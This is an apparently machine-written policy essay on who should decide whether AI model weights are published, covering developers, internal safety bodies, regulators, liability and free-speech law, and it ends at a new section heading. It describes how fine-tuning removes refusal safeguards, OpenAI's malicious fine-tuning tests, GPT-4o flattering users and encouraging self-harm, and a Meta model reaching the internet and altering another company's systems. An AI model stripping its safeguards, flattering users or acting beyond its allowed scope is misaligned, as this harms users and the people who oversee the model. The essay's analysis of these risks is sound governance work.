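# Who should hold authority over model weight release decisions

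## What a weight release decision is and who makes it now

An AI language model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights, which hold what the model learned in training. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model. A developer may spend hundreds of millions of dollars on the weights of a leading model. It can then keep the file on its own or a partner's servers and let customers use the model over the internet (a hosted model), or post the file for anyone to download (an open-weight model). The choice to post the file is the weight release decision. Companies, governments and researchers disagree about who should have the power to make or block that decision.

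The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists seven grades of access, from models that no outsider can use, through chatbots and programming interfaces, to releases that include weights, training data and code with no restriction on use. Most models that people call "open source" don't reach that last grade. None of the sixteen notable open releases covered in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) includes the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. The distinction that matters for authority is whether the weights are public, which is where Zhang (2026) draws the line in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*. A developer can still attach terms of use to public weights, but Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, doubt that such terms hold. Meta's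 open-weight models were allegedly used for Chinese military purposes although Meta's terms forbade it.

### Why nobody can take a release back

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls release "one-directional" because a developer can open a closed model later but cannot undo a release.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model. Outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the earlier one. That August it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which people have since downloaded more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, the main online library of models. If a similar fault had turned up in gpt-oss-120b,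 OpenAI could have posted a corrected file, but every existing copy would have kept working as before. Hugging Face can delete a model from its site, and Bengio and colleagues count this as a real barrier to casual misuse, but a determined person will find a copy that someone else has stored or reposted.

Governments face the same limit. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreigner could use two of its hosted models. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off worldwide (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). A developer that has published a model's weights cannot switch off the copies other people have downloaded.

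The developer also loses control over how the copies behave. Some safeguards are separate filters that check the model's inputs and outputs, and a person running a private copy can leave them off. Others are in the weights, because the model has been trained to refuse dangerous requests. A little further training, known as fine-tuning, removes that tendency to refuse. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), drawing on the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that this takes a few dozen training examples and some minutes of work. Developers have also tried to make models "unlearn" hazardous knowledge, but Tse and colleagues report that fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has undone the best of these methods.

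The most robust defence so far is to keep hazardous material out of the training data, because nobody can restore a capability that the model never learned. Bengio and colleagues rate this as ten times more effective against malicious fine-tuning than defences that developers add afterwards. But one attempt at filtering did not work on gpt-oss, according to Casper and colleagues. A user can also give a filtered model the missing information through a search tool.

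Releasing weights also ends most monitoring. The operator of a hosted model can watch for abuse, limit use and block a customer, while locally run copies mostly escape these controls (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, *Beyond Release*, 2025). This matters for who should decide, because whoever approves a release will learn rather little about whether it was a mistake.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* objects that restricting open weights blocks only one way to get a model without safeguards, since researchers stripped the safeguards from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a hosted model, through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service. That is true, but OpenAI could prevent this by refusing a customer or ending the service. The cost of running a large model is a stronger objection. Solaiman and colleagues calculated that running Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took at least eight high-end processors, at an upfront cost of $200,000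 or more. Most people don't own such hardware, but they can rent it, and they don't need to know how to remove safeguards if a well-funded team does it once and posts the result.

### Five powers inside one decision

Authority over release consists of at least five powers, and different people can hold them: setting the criterion a model has to meet, gathering evidence on whether it does, making the decision, enforcing that decision on a developer or website operator who would rather ignore it, and hearing appeals.

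Different parties can hold different powers over a weight release. In August 2026, Z.AI, a Chinese developer that co-wrote the framework of Tse and colleagues, let security partners it had vetted examine its GLM-5.3 model in controlled settings. It then widened hosted access, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Outsiders thus contributed to the evidence, while the company kept control of the criterion and the decision. The framework likewise separates thresholds, analysis and the release decision, but has the developer run all three steps. Özcan and colleagues would instead have safety institutes and outside experts define the thresholds and assess the models, and governments enforce the result. The two schemes conflict less than they seem to, since a company that insists on making the decision might still accept a criterion written by someone else.

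A popular criterion for releasing weights is marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond what people can already do with existing models and other tools. Bengio and colleagues warn that marginal risk is hard to estimate, and that small increases across many releases can add up to a large one. This accumulation is partly a problem of authority, because if every developer considers only the risk it adds, nobody is responsible for the total.

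Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". So a body that must allow a release unless someone shows it is dangerous will act very differently from one that must refuse unless someone shows it is safe, even with the same test results.

Sceptics expect outside control to fail at enforcement. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) proposes banning models that fail a government assessment and enforcing the ban through Hugging Face and the big cloud companies. The reporter Tony Peng, whom MacCarthy quotes, objects that weights spread around the world in minutes, so a US ban would stop only law-abiding Americans. MacCarthy replies that a ban would push the model underground, where ordinary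 companies would not want it. Both are probably right, since a ban could end most commercial use of a model and still do little about an attacker who has a copy, or about anyone beyond the reach of US law. For this reason, MacCarthy also wants cooperation with China.

Irreversibility also makes appeals more useful to developers than to opponents of a release. A developer that is refused permission and wins on appeal can still publish, though the delay of some months may hurt it badly in a fast-moving market. A member of the public who thinks a release is reckless can gain nothing from an appeal once the weights are out. Such an appeal would be useful only if the rules required a waiting period before publication.

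### How strong an outside body's power can be

Proposals to involve outsiders often include "pre-release review", in which an outside body examines the model before release. The term doesn't specify what happens if the reviewers object to what they find.

The weakest power outside reviewers can have is to give advice, which the developer may ignore. A power of delay lets them hold the release for a set time, and a veto lets them stop it. The strongest power is a licence, meaning here a permission that the law requires the developer to get from a public authority before release, not the terms of use that developers attach to their models. If the outside body does nothing, a developer subject to a veto can release the model, but one that needs a licence cannot. A slow or understaffed licensing authority therefore blocks releases even when it has found no fault with them. Krueger's point matters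 most here, because an authority that demanded proof of safety might never grant a licence.

Orders after release are harder to rank. A regulator may order a provider to stop supplying a model (withdrawal) or to take it back (recall). For a hosted model, such an order can be about as effective as a veto, as Anthropic's customers found in June. For published weights, it stops the developer and any website that complies from distributing more copies, but it doesn't affect the copies already out. The order may look as severe as a veto in law, but for open weights it has less effect than a delay, which at least applies while the developer still has the only copy.

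Authority that is weak on paper can also be strong in practice. MacCarthy considers the US government's voluntary review of new models voluntary in name only, because a company that declines has reason to fear export controls or some other intervention.

### Who decides now

The question first drew wide attention in 2019. In February OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, but published only a much smaller version, saying that people might use the full model to produce deceptive or abusive text in bulk. It published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Outside researchers helped study the risks in the meantime, but OpenAI chose the criterion and the timetable, and no outside body had the power to make it wait or publish. OpenAI also could not stop others from releasing similar models.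 In August two researchers, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own replica of the full model, more than two months before OpenAI released the original.

In December 2026, developers still decide in most places whether to release a model's weights, though the developers making that decision have changed. In September, Hedlin (2026) wrote in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that most of the capable open-weight models were Chinese, naming Z.AI's GLM 5.3, Moonshot's Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3.8. Özcan and colleagues note that the French company Mistral is known for its open-weight models, and MacCarthy counts the start-up Reflection AI among the American developers that offer them. OpenAI and Meta have also published weights.

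These models are not far behind the best hosted ones. Mozilla cites an average gap of about four months, and Hedlin reports a July estimate from the UK's AI Security Institute that put the lag in cyber capabilities at four to seven months. Deciding whether to publish a model's weights therefore means deciding whether to release capabilities that were at the frontier months earlier.

Developers make that decision without a shared standard. Özcan and colleagues complained in 2025 that one company could freely publish, after minimal testing, the kind of model that another considered too dangerous to release. More than a year later, Tse and colleagues still find no consensus on how to manage the risks of open weights. As a precaution, OpenAI tested versions of gpt-oss that had been fine-tuned for harm and reported that they did not reach high capability thresholds, as Bengio and colleagues recount.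 According to Zhang, OpenAI's assessment also concluded that the release could add new biological capabilities. OpenAI evaluated these findings itself and published the weights.

Governments have not taken over weight release decisions. British and American agencies have named restrictions on open release among the strongest safeguards available, but Zhang finds no clear mechanism for imposing them. In the United States, the White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) sets up a voluntary review and expressly does not authorise a licensing requirement. As of August, the review left out open models (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026), although officials were considering whether to include them (Mitchell, *SCOOP*, 2026). The EU can issue orders after release, and China's 2023 rules on generative AI services deal mainly with content.

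The candidates for authority over release thus start from very unequal positions.

| Candidate | Power over weight releases today | Power its supporters want for it |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's leadership | Sets the criterion, runs the tests and decides | To keep the decision, guided by voluntary standards |
| A board, trust or safety committee inside the developer | Varies by company, from advice to delay | A veto that the chief executive cannot override |
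| An independent expert panel | Advice, where the developer invites it | Guaranteed access to models, with a power of delay or veto |
| The US government | Voluntary review, without open models as of August 2026; no general licence | Mandatory review and a ban on models that fail; in some proposals a licence |
| The EU AI Office | Demands for information, evaluations, and orders after release | Firm use of these powers, with evidence in hand before publication |
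| Chinese regulators | Rules on public AI services, mainly about content | Shared rules on risk disclosure and prohibited uses for open models |
| An international body | None; scientific assessments only | Common thresholds; in the most ambitious proposals, binding control over the most capable models |

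## The case for letting the developer decide

The developer's leadership already makes most weight release decisions, so its supporters are mainly asking governments to leave things as they are. Twenty-five companies and organisations made this case to American policymakers in a July 2026 joint letter, NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories included Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and Hugging Face, and many sell open models or the chips and services that run them. They concede that published weights are "beyond the original developer's control", but ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models".

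A 2026 opinion piece in the Washington Examiner says more bluntly that the government "should not require federal permission before Americans can publish model weights". The dri.es blog post *Responsibility follows control* would allow a government to block a release, but only rarely.

### Knowledge and concentrated power

A developer knows things about its model that an outsider cannot learn quickly. Its staff chose the training data, watched the model fail and tested versions that nobody else has seen. A regulator, by contrast, has to write rules for models in general. In a comment to the US government, Abundance Institute (2024) doubted that anyone could distinguish well between degrees of openness, because it expected dozens or even hundreds of them.

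This argument better supports having the developer gather the evidence than having it make the decision. The effects of a release depend partly on who will alter the model and on what other developers have already published, and the developer has no special knowledge of either. Outsiders may also learn about a model's faults late. MacCarthy describes how Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a hosted model, reached the internet during a cybersecurity test and altered another company's systems. Meta opened the model to the public on 9 July 2026 and disclosed the incident on 5 August, when it was planning to publish the weights of a newer version.

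The letter's signatories put more weight on competition. They argue that if a few companies control all the advanced models, the result is "a small number of single points of failure". Open weights let a customer keep its data on its own machines and change suppliers. They also let network defenders use models as capable as the attackers' models.

A gatekeeper could make concentration worse. The Open Source Initiative's *Openness Made All of This Possible* argues that restrictions would hurt start-ups more than the leading laboratories. The piece is about limits on Chinese open models, but a licence could have a similar effect, since a large company can bear legal fees and months of delay more easily than a small one. The law professor Nita Farahany relays the suspicion that some calls for regulation protect business models, noting that OpenAI had gone years without publishing an open-weight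 model. But the large companies have not all acted the same way. OpenAI and Google later joined the July letter and Anthropic did not, according to Techdirt's *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026).

Officials with power over releases could also misuse it. Londono (2026), in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, warns that the US government's power to punish AI companies has few clear limits. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that the Defense Department had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic by labelling it a "supply chain risk", according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). An official who could refuse a developer a licence could retaliate less visibly.

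But most of these arguments support open weights, which developers don't always want. A developer with full authority over release may keep its best models closed, as the leading American laboratories do. Someone worried mainly about concentration might therefore want to limit developers' authority by requiring them to publish more.

### Marginal risk and the advice to wait

Supporters of developer authority also argue that most releases add little to what people can already do. The Wilson Center's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* applies this argument to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attacker needs practical skill, a laboratory, materials and equipment, none of which a model's text supplies, and must also get past purchasing controls and the screening of synthetic DNA orders. Hosted models can give much of the same written help, and foreign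 open models will stay available however the United States regulates its own developers.

This argument is persuasive for a model that only matches what others have published, but much weaker for the first open model with a new capability. It also fits biology better than computer crime, because breaking into a network takes no laboratory or controlled materials. The comparison with hosted models is too favorable to open release, since the operator of a hosted model can cut an attacker off.

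The US government accepted a cautious version of the argument in 2024. The White House had asked the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, for advice on models with public weights. In its *Recommendations*, NTIA found too little evidence of marginal risk either to justify restrictions at the time or to rule them out for the future. It added that a ban would make the evidence harder to get, because researchers learn about open models by working with them.

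NTIA wanted the government to monitor the risks in the meantime. For each risk, officials would choose warning signs, set a threshold for each and list possible responses. They would collect evidence, compare it with the thresholds, and consider acting if the marginal risks substantially outweighed the benefits. The responses included requiring a licence before release and banning the publication of certain weights. NTIA warned against defining risky models by size alone, because Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion weights had beaten the older Llama 2 with 70 billion on several tests.

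One of the main warning signs was the performance of closed models, since open models tend to reach the same capabilities later. NTIA called this lag the "policymaking runway". It noted that restrictions work best before a capability has appeared in any open model, and admitted that the government could not yet monitor many of the risks.

This plan works only if officials have enough time to respond. Mozilla cites an average gap of about four months by 2026. In that time officials would have to notice a new capability in a hosted model, judge the danger and obtain the legal power to act, and Congress rarely passes a contested law so quickly. Waiting for evidence is therefore safe only if the power to restrict already exists. NTIA thought export law might provide that power, but in May 2025 the Trump administration withdrew the rule that would have created an export-control category for model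 weights, according to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog.

### A safe harbour in exchange for releases

Two recent appeals ask the US government to support open weights. In one, on 2 December 2026, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, saying that companies in many industries benefit from them, partly through lower AI costs (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). Lower costs are a good reason to want open models in general, but they don't help anyone decide whether to publish a particular model that may be dangerous.

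Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) makes the other, more ambitious proposal. It first criticizes how developers use their discretion. American companies release open models irregularly, so customers cannot plan around them and turn to Chinese models such as Qwen and DeepSeek. The leading labs hold back even their older models, partly because they fear distillation, in which someone trains a smaller model to imitate a stronger one.

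Those laboratories also want something from Congress. They have asked for a safe harbour from antitrust law, which can punish rival companies for working together, so that they can cooperate against security threats, including Chinese theft and distillation of their models. The Manhattan Institute proposes a trade:

| | Terms of the proposed trade |
|---|---|
| Who takes part | Laboratories that choose to claim the safe harbour |
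| What they get | Legal room to cooperate on safety and against theft and distillation |
| What they give | Capable open-weight versions of their models, on a predictable schedule |
| Condition for each release | The model passes independent risk evaluations |

The institute expects the public to benefit from lower prices. Any company with servers can offer an open model, so competition pushes the price towards the cost of computing.

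The protection covers antitrust law but not liability for what people do with the weights. A participating developer would also have less authority than it has now. It could not indefinitely withhold a model that had passed the evaluations, and a model that had failed would not count towards its obligations under the plan. Much would therefore depend on who ran the evaluations and what a pass required. A developer that did not want the safe harbour could ignore the plan, and so could the Chinese companies that publish most of the capable open models.

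### Whether liability can replace permission

Liability for harm might still make developers careful even if nobody has to approve a release. The Abundance Institute prefers enforcement after harm to restrictions in advance. Courts would then deal with actual damage, and harmless releases would go ahead without delay. Farahany relays a proposal to copy the "adverse event reporting" that the US Food and Drug Administration uses for medicines, so that policymakers track real harms and rely less on guesses.

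Liability works only if the victim can win a case against someone who can pay. Suppose a developer publishes a model, a stranger removes its safeguards and posts the altered copy, and a criminal uses that copy to shut down a hospital's computers. The criminal may be abroad, unknown or penniless, and the stranger may be anonymous. The developer is easy to find and probably has money, but it will argue that other people altered its product and committed the crime. In American law that defence is often strong, though it weakens if the developer could have foreseen the misuse. The hospital would also have to prove which model the criminal used, and the signatories of NVIDIA's letter themselves call modified versions "difficult to trace".

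*Responsibility follows control* proposes dividing blame by applying each rule to whoever controls the relevant decision. Carmakers certify that their cars meet safety standards, and drivers pass a test. In many American states, a bar that serves a visibly drunk customer can be liable if that customer later hurts someone. The principle is reasonable, but the bar is an awkward comparison for open weights. Bar staff can see who is drunk and refuse to serve them, whereas a developer that publishes weights cannot see who downloads them and knows that some of those people will remove the safeguards. One could conclude either that the developer is not responsible for what strangers do, or that it should answer for giving up the chance to check them.

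Some defenders of developer authority also want developers to face little liability. The Washington Examiner piece objects to making developers "indefinitely liable for what unknown third parties later build". The word "indefinitely" may leave room for a time limit. But someone who rejects both permission before release and liability after it is relying mainly on the developer's conscience and reputation.

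A further problem arises when the harm is larger than the company. Let *p* be the probability that a release leads to a catastrophe, *H* the cost of that catastrophe, *W* the most the developer could pay, and *q* the chance that a court makes it pay. The expected costs are then:

- to society: *p* × *H*
- to the developer: *p* × *q* × the smaller of *H* and *W*

In an example with invented figures, a catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening and would cause $1 trillion in harm. A court is certain to hold the developer liable, but the developer could pay at most $10 billion. Society's expected loss is $1 billion, while the developer's is $10 million. A $100 million safeguard that removed the risk would be well worth it for society, but the developer would lose money by paying for it. If the chance of losing in court were one in two, the developer's expected loss would fall to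 $5 million.

Economists call a company judgment-proof when it can't pay for the harm it causes. Lawmakers can require insurance, but insurers will cover a catastrophe only up to some limit. The United States requires operators of nuclear power plants to have a licence, carry insurance and contribute to a shared fund after a serious accident, and it caps their total liability. Liability can therefore help a good deal with fraud or a privacy breach, where the company can pay for the damage, but much less with the disasters that lead people to propose licences. An American court would also struggle to collect from a Chinese developer with no assets in the United States, although an American licensing requirement would be similarly hard to enforce against that developer.

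### Whether publishing weights is speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids laws that abridge the freedom of speech, could keep the decision with developers even if they make it badly. If publishing weights is speech, a law that requires government permission to publish them is a prior restraint, which courts presume is invalid. This argument applies only to American governments, so it doesn't stop a company's own board from blocking a release or bind European regulators.

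Its main precedent comes from the 1990s. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, had written an encryption method called Snuffle. Export rules required him to get the State Department's permission to publish it, and the department refused permission both for his paper and for the source code, the human-readable text of the program. Bernstein sued. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, follows *Bernstein v. United States* through the courts:

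1. The district court ruled that source code is expression, much like mathematical or musical notation. It said the same of object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs.
2. A panel of three judges of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed about source code by two votes to one, because cryptographers use it to explain ideas to each other. The majority expressly left object code out of the ruling. It also rejected the government's argument that code loses protection because it makes a computer do something.
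3. The Ninth Circuit then agreed to rehear the case with more judges and withdrew the opinion. Before the rehearing, the government settled and let Bernstein publish.

The appeals court's opinion therefore has no legal force, although other courts have cited it. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court also held that the First Amendment protects source code. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), however, the court accepted that a program for breaking DVD copy protection was speech but upheld an order against distributing it, because the order was aimed at what the program did.

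Rozenshtein thinks weights are much less like speech than source code is. A programmer can read source code and learn how it works. The weights of a large model are billions of numbers, and even an expert has to run the model or analyse it with other software to learn anything from them. He borrows an example from the legal scholar Orin Kerr. Handing someone a padlock may be the best way to explain how it works, but that doesn't make padlocks speech. Almost any object expresses information about itself, so a test that counted this as speech would protect almost everything.

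He developed the point with Peter Salib and Doni Bloomfield in Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, which defended SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor later vetoed. They note that conduct counts as expression if someone means to convey a particular message and the audience is likely to understand it. Nobody writes a model's weights by hand or can read a message in them. They compare a safety rule to a ban on outdoor fires in a dry year, which is lawful even though it temporarily stops protesters from burning effigies.

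All three accept limits. They say that a law against AI systems that criticise the government would be unconstitutional, and that a regulator that rejected every safety certificate without reading it would probably lose in court. Rozenshtein also accepts that a person might publish weights as a protest, or that a ban might interfere with people's right to use a model. However, most users do not need the weights, because they use models over the internet.

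Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, replies that the comparison with code is mistaken because weights are data, and the instructions that use them are in other parts of the software. In a language model, the data represent a huge collection of human speech, which the developer selected and weighted to give the model a certain outlook. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts would answer differently from one trained only on MSNBC transcripts. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a curated collection of other people's speech as expression, even where algorithms do the curating. People can't read raw weights, but they can't read the raw data of a digital photograph either, and the First Amendment protects photographs.

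On this view, a law against publishing a language model has to pass strict scrutiny, meaning it must serve a compelling interest and restrict no more than it needs to. Paradis notes that laws protecting national security have sometimes passed this test. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) argues for protection on similar grounds, including editorial control and the public's right to receive information.

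Paradis is right that a file can be speech even if people can't read it. But a photograph file produces the one picture its maker wanted people to see, while a language model produces endless text that its developer never saw and might disown. His theory also covers only language models, and he assumes that a model of protein folding gets only the protection that scientific data get. A law's purpose probably matters more than the nature of the file it restricts. A rule that blocks models able to help build a weapon resembles the order in *Corley*, which targeted what a program did. If officials could block a model for the political views in its output, Paradis's objection would be much stronger.

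No American court has decided whether publishing model weights is protected speech. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) discusses an early test case in California, but that case concerns rules that make AI companies disclose information. Regulation also faces legal obstacles besides free speech. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) concludes that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models.

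### A licence that could survive either answer

A licensing law might be constitutional even if weights count as speech. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, distinguish two kinds of prior restraint. One is a direct ban on publishing particular information, which the government can justify only by showing a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. The other is an administrative scheme in which people apply for permission under set procedures. They think the First Amendment probably doesn't protect weights, and that courts would probably allow a licensing scheme even if it did. They expect administrative law to be a bigger obstacle, because Congress would have to pass a new statute and agencies may work too slowly for AI.

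The Supreme Court set the classic conditions for such schemes in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Maryland made cinemas submit every film to a board of censors. Ronald Freedman showed a film without submitting it, although the state agreed that the board would have approved it. The Court overturned his conviction because the procedure could keep a lawful film off the screen for too long. It held that a censor must either issue a licence or go to court within a short, fixed time, and must carry the burden of proving that the film is unprotected. Any restraint before the court rules must be brief, and the court must rule promptly.

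These conditions may not all apply to weights. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Court required only clear standards and access to a court for permits unrelated to the content of speech. Lawyers could argue for or against applying this lower standard to a licence that depends on whether a model can explain how to make a pathogen.

Writing in October, Vagle (2026) called it unclear whether model weights are speech. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, he proposed that any licensing regime should include First Amendment protections regardless. A law that would be lawful if weights are speech would also be lawful if they are not.

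If Congress followed *Freedman*, the agency would have less power than the word "licence" suggests. It would have to show by a deadline that a model was dangerous, and if it missed the deadline, the developer could publish. The agency could delay a release on its own, but could veto it only if a judge agreed. Given Krueger's point about the limits of testing, this would put the burden of proof on the party that could meet it.

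A deadline for review is also riskier for weights than it was for films. A cinema can show a wrongly delayed film later, but nobody can recall a model's weights after a court wrongly allows their release. Congress could reduce that risk by starting the review period only after the developer hands over the model and its test results, so that the developer could not use up the time by withholding evidence.

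## Boards, trusts and safety committees inside the developer

A company can give a board committee, a trust or a safety officer the power to stop a launch, so that the release decision stays inside the company but isn't left to the executives who have to sell the model. This keeps some strengths of developer authority, since these people can read unpublished test results, question the staff who ran the tests and act within days. It also avoids the objections to state control that concern official retaliation and free speech.

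Whether an internal body can oversee weight releases effectively depends on who chooses its members, what information they get, whether they can refuse a release, and who can overrule or replace them. The main arrangements differ a good deal. The entries for Google DeepMind and Meta are based on the frameworks those companies published in 2025.

| Body | Who appoints it | What it sees | Power over a release | Who can overrule or replace it |
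|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | OpenAI's leadership | Test results and planned safeguards | Advice | The chief executive |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The nonprofit's board | Management's briefings on major releases | Delay until its concerns are met | The nonprofit's board |
| Anthropic's responsible scaling officer | Anthropic | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | Decides jointly with the chief executive | The company's board |
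| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | The sitting trustees | Advance notice of certain actions | Advice, and the election of most directors | Founders and employees together |
| Google DeepMind's review councils | Google's management | Safety assessments of projects and models | Recommendation or approval | Google's executives |
| Meta's senior decision-makers | Meta's management | Risk assessments by staff and outside experts | Decision | Mark Zuckerberg, who controls most shareholder votes |

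On paper, Google DeepMind's framework gives a governance body something close to a veto. If a model has reached a listed dangerous capability, the company makes it generally available only after that body accepts the written case that it is safe. But the company's safety councils consist of insiders. In 2023 the chief operating officer co-chaired the Responsibility and Safety Council, which reviews projects, while a separate AGI Safety Council considered extreme risks. The councils' judgement matters for open weights because Google releases the weights of its Gemma models.

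Meta's framework gives no separate body the power to stop a release. Meta created an independent Oversight Board, but it rules on Facebook and Instagram posts and has no authority over models.

### OpenAI's two committees

Under OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework, a Safety Advisory Group of staff examines the evidence on catastrophic risk and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone he names, decides and can accept any remaining risk. The board's Safety and Security Committee can ask for information and review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

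The committee began with less authority. When OpenAI (2024) announced it in May of that year, its members included the chief executive, Sam Altman, and it could only make recommendations to the full board. The Decoder reported that the committee recommended changes after a 90-day review. Altman left the committee in September, and Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. OpenAI promised to brief the committee on major releases and to give it, along with the full board, "the authority to delay a release until safety concerns are addressed".

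An open-ended delay is effectively a veto if the committee's members refuse to lift it. Kolter described the power more mildly in an interview carried by UNB, saying "We can request delays of model releases until certain conditions are met," although Fortune (2025) described the committee as having authority to halt releases. OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, made in October 2025 when it restructured as a more conventional company, confirm the committee's authority, so OpenAI would find it harder to abolish the committee quietly.

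The committee's independence is still limited. Its other three members also sit on the company's board, and management supplies most of what it knows.

### Anthropic's officer and its trust

Anthropic does not release the weights of its Claude models, but it has the most elaborate internal checks of any large developer. Under the Responsible Scaling Policy it adopted in October 2024, the chief executive and a responsible scaling officer together decide whether a model's safeguards are good enough. Before going ahead, they send their decision and the evidence to the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust.

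The officer is a weak check if he shares the chief executive's interests. Anthropic gave the job to Jared Kaplan, one of its seven co-founders. Each co-founder owns about 240 million shares, according to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which weakens the financial motive but doesn't remove it.

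Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is further from management. It has five seats, and the trustees choose their own successors. Anthropic says they hold no equity in the company and take no share of its profits. The trust elects four of the company's seven directors. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, says that the trust can also block important decisions. But Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic's share filing, the trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management. Both can be true if the trust blocks decisions through the directors it elects.

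The trust can influence a weight release only if it hears about the plan before publication. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) notes that the company must tell the trust before it transfers a sufficiently capable model. Publishing weights transfers a model to everyone, so the rule ought to cover it, but its drafters may have had a sale in mind.

The same post described a practical weakness. In early October 2026, one of the trust's four board seats was empty. If the three directors elected by the trust had opposed a release and the other three had supported it, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, would have broken the tie.

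Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, left the trust in August to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, as Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*. A trustee who might want such a job has a reason to stay on good terms with management, though Cuéllar's move doesn't mean he had been lenient.

In *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, Yoshino and Lemos (2026), two members of Meta's Oversight Board, criticise the trust's unpublished agreement and one-year terms. They recommend funding that the company cannot withdraw, fixed terms, dismissal only for cause, and published reasons for decisions. They report that their board has issued more than 200 decisions binding on Meta, but those decisions were about whether to leave up or take down particular content, which costs Meta far less than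 shelving an expensive new model.

### How OpenAI decided to publish gpt-oss

OpenAI's release of gpt-oss-120b and a smaller model in August 2025 is one of the best-documented weight release decisions. Altman had announced the plan in March and postponed the release twice. The second time, in July, he said OpenAI needed more safety tests before an irreversible release.

The main criterion was whether the model reached "High" capability under the Preparedness Framework. In biology, this means roughly that a model could give a novice real help in making a known biological or chemical weapon. The framework requires strong safeguards for such a model, and these cannot be maintained once the weights are published, so a finding of "High" would have made publication very hard to justify.

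The unaltered gpt-oss-120b fell below that level. Because attackers would alter it, OpenAI's researchers did so first, which they called malicious fine-tuning. They rewarded the model for complying with dangerous requests until it almost stopped refusing. They also improved its biology skills by giving it a web browser and training it on tasks related to creating biological threats. It learned to hack better through exercises in which it had to break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of text.

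The altered model did worse overall than o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had already rated below "High" in both fields, though the gap was small in places. On a test of tacit knowledge and troubleshooting in biology, Zhang reports, gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below o3, and the best models were within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. Open models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well. OpenAI judged that the release would add little, if anything, to open models' biological capabilities.

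Three outside reviewers examined the method: the evaluation group METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang. They read a draft of the research paper, received unpublished details and questioned the researchers for an hour. They had no vote on the release but made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers had marked as most urgent, and added a new test of whether the model could find mistakes in laboratory procedures.

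The Safety Advisory Group then concluded that the model had not reached "High" capability in either field, even after this fine-tuning. OpenAI published the weights on 5 August. Under the framework, the final decision belonged to the company's leadership, and OpenAI's account of the release describes no separate decision by the board's committee.

OpenAI did serious work, testing the model as an attacker might use it, paying for training that few attackers could afford, and publishing results that were not all favourable. But OpenAI also set the threshold and appointed the group that applied it. The comparison with o3 depended on OpenAI's earlier judgement that o3 was below "High", so an error there would have carried over to gpt-oss. The tests also measured what OpenAI could get the model to do with 2025 methods, while other people can keep trying with better ones.

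### Few known cases of an internal body saying no

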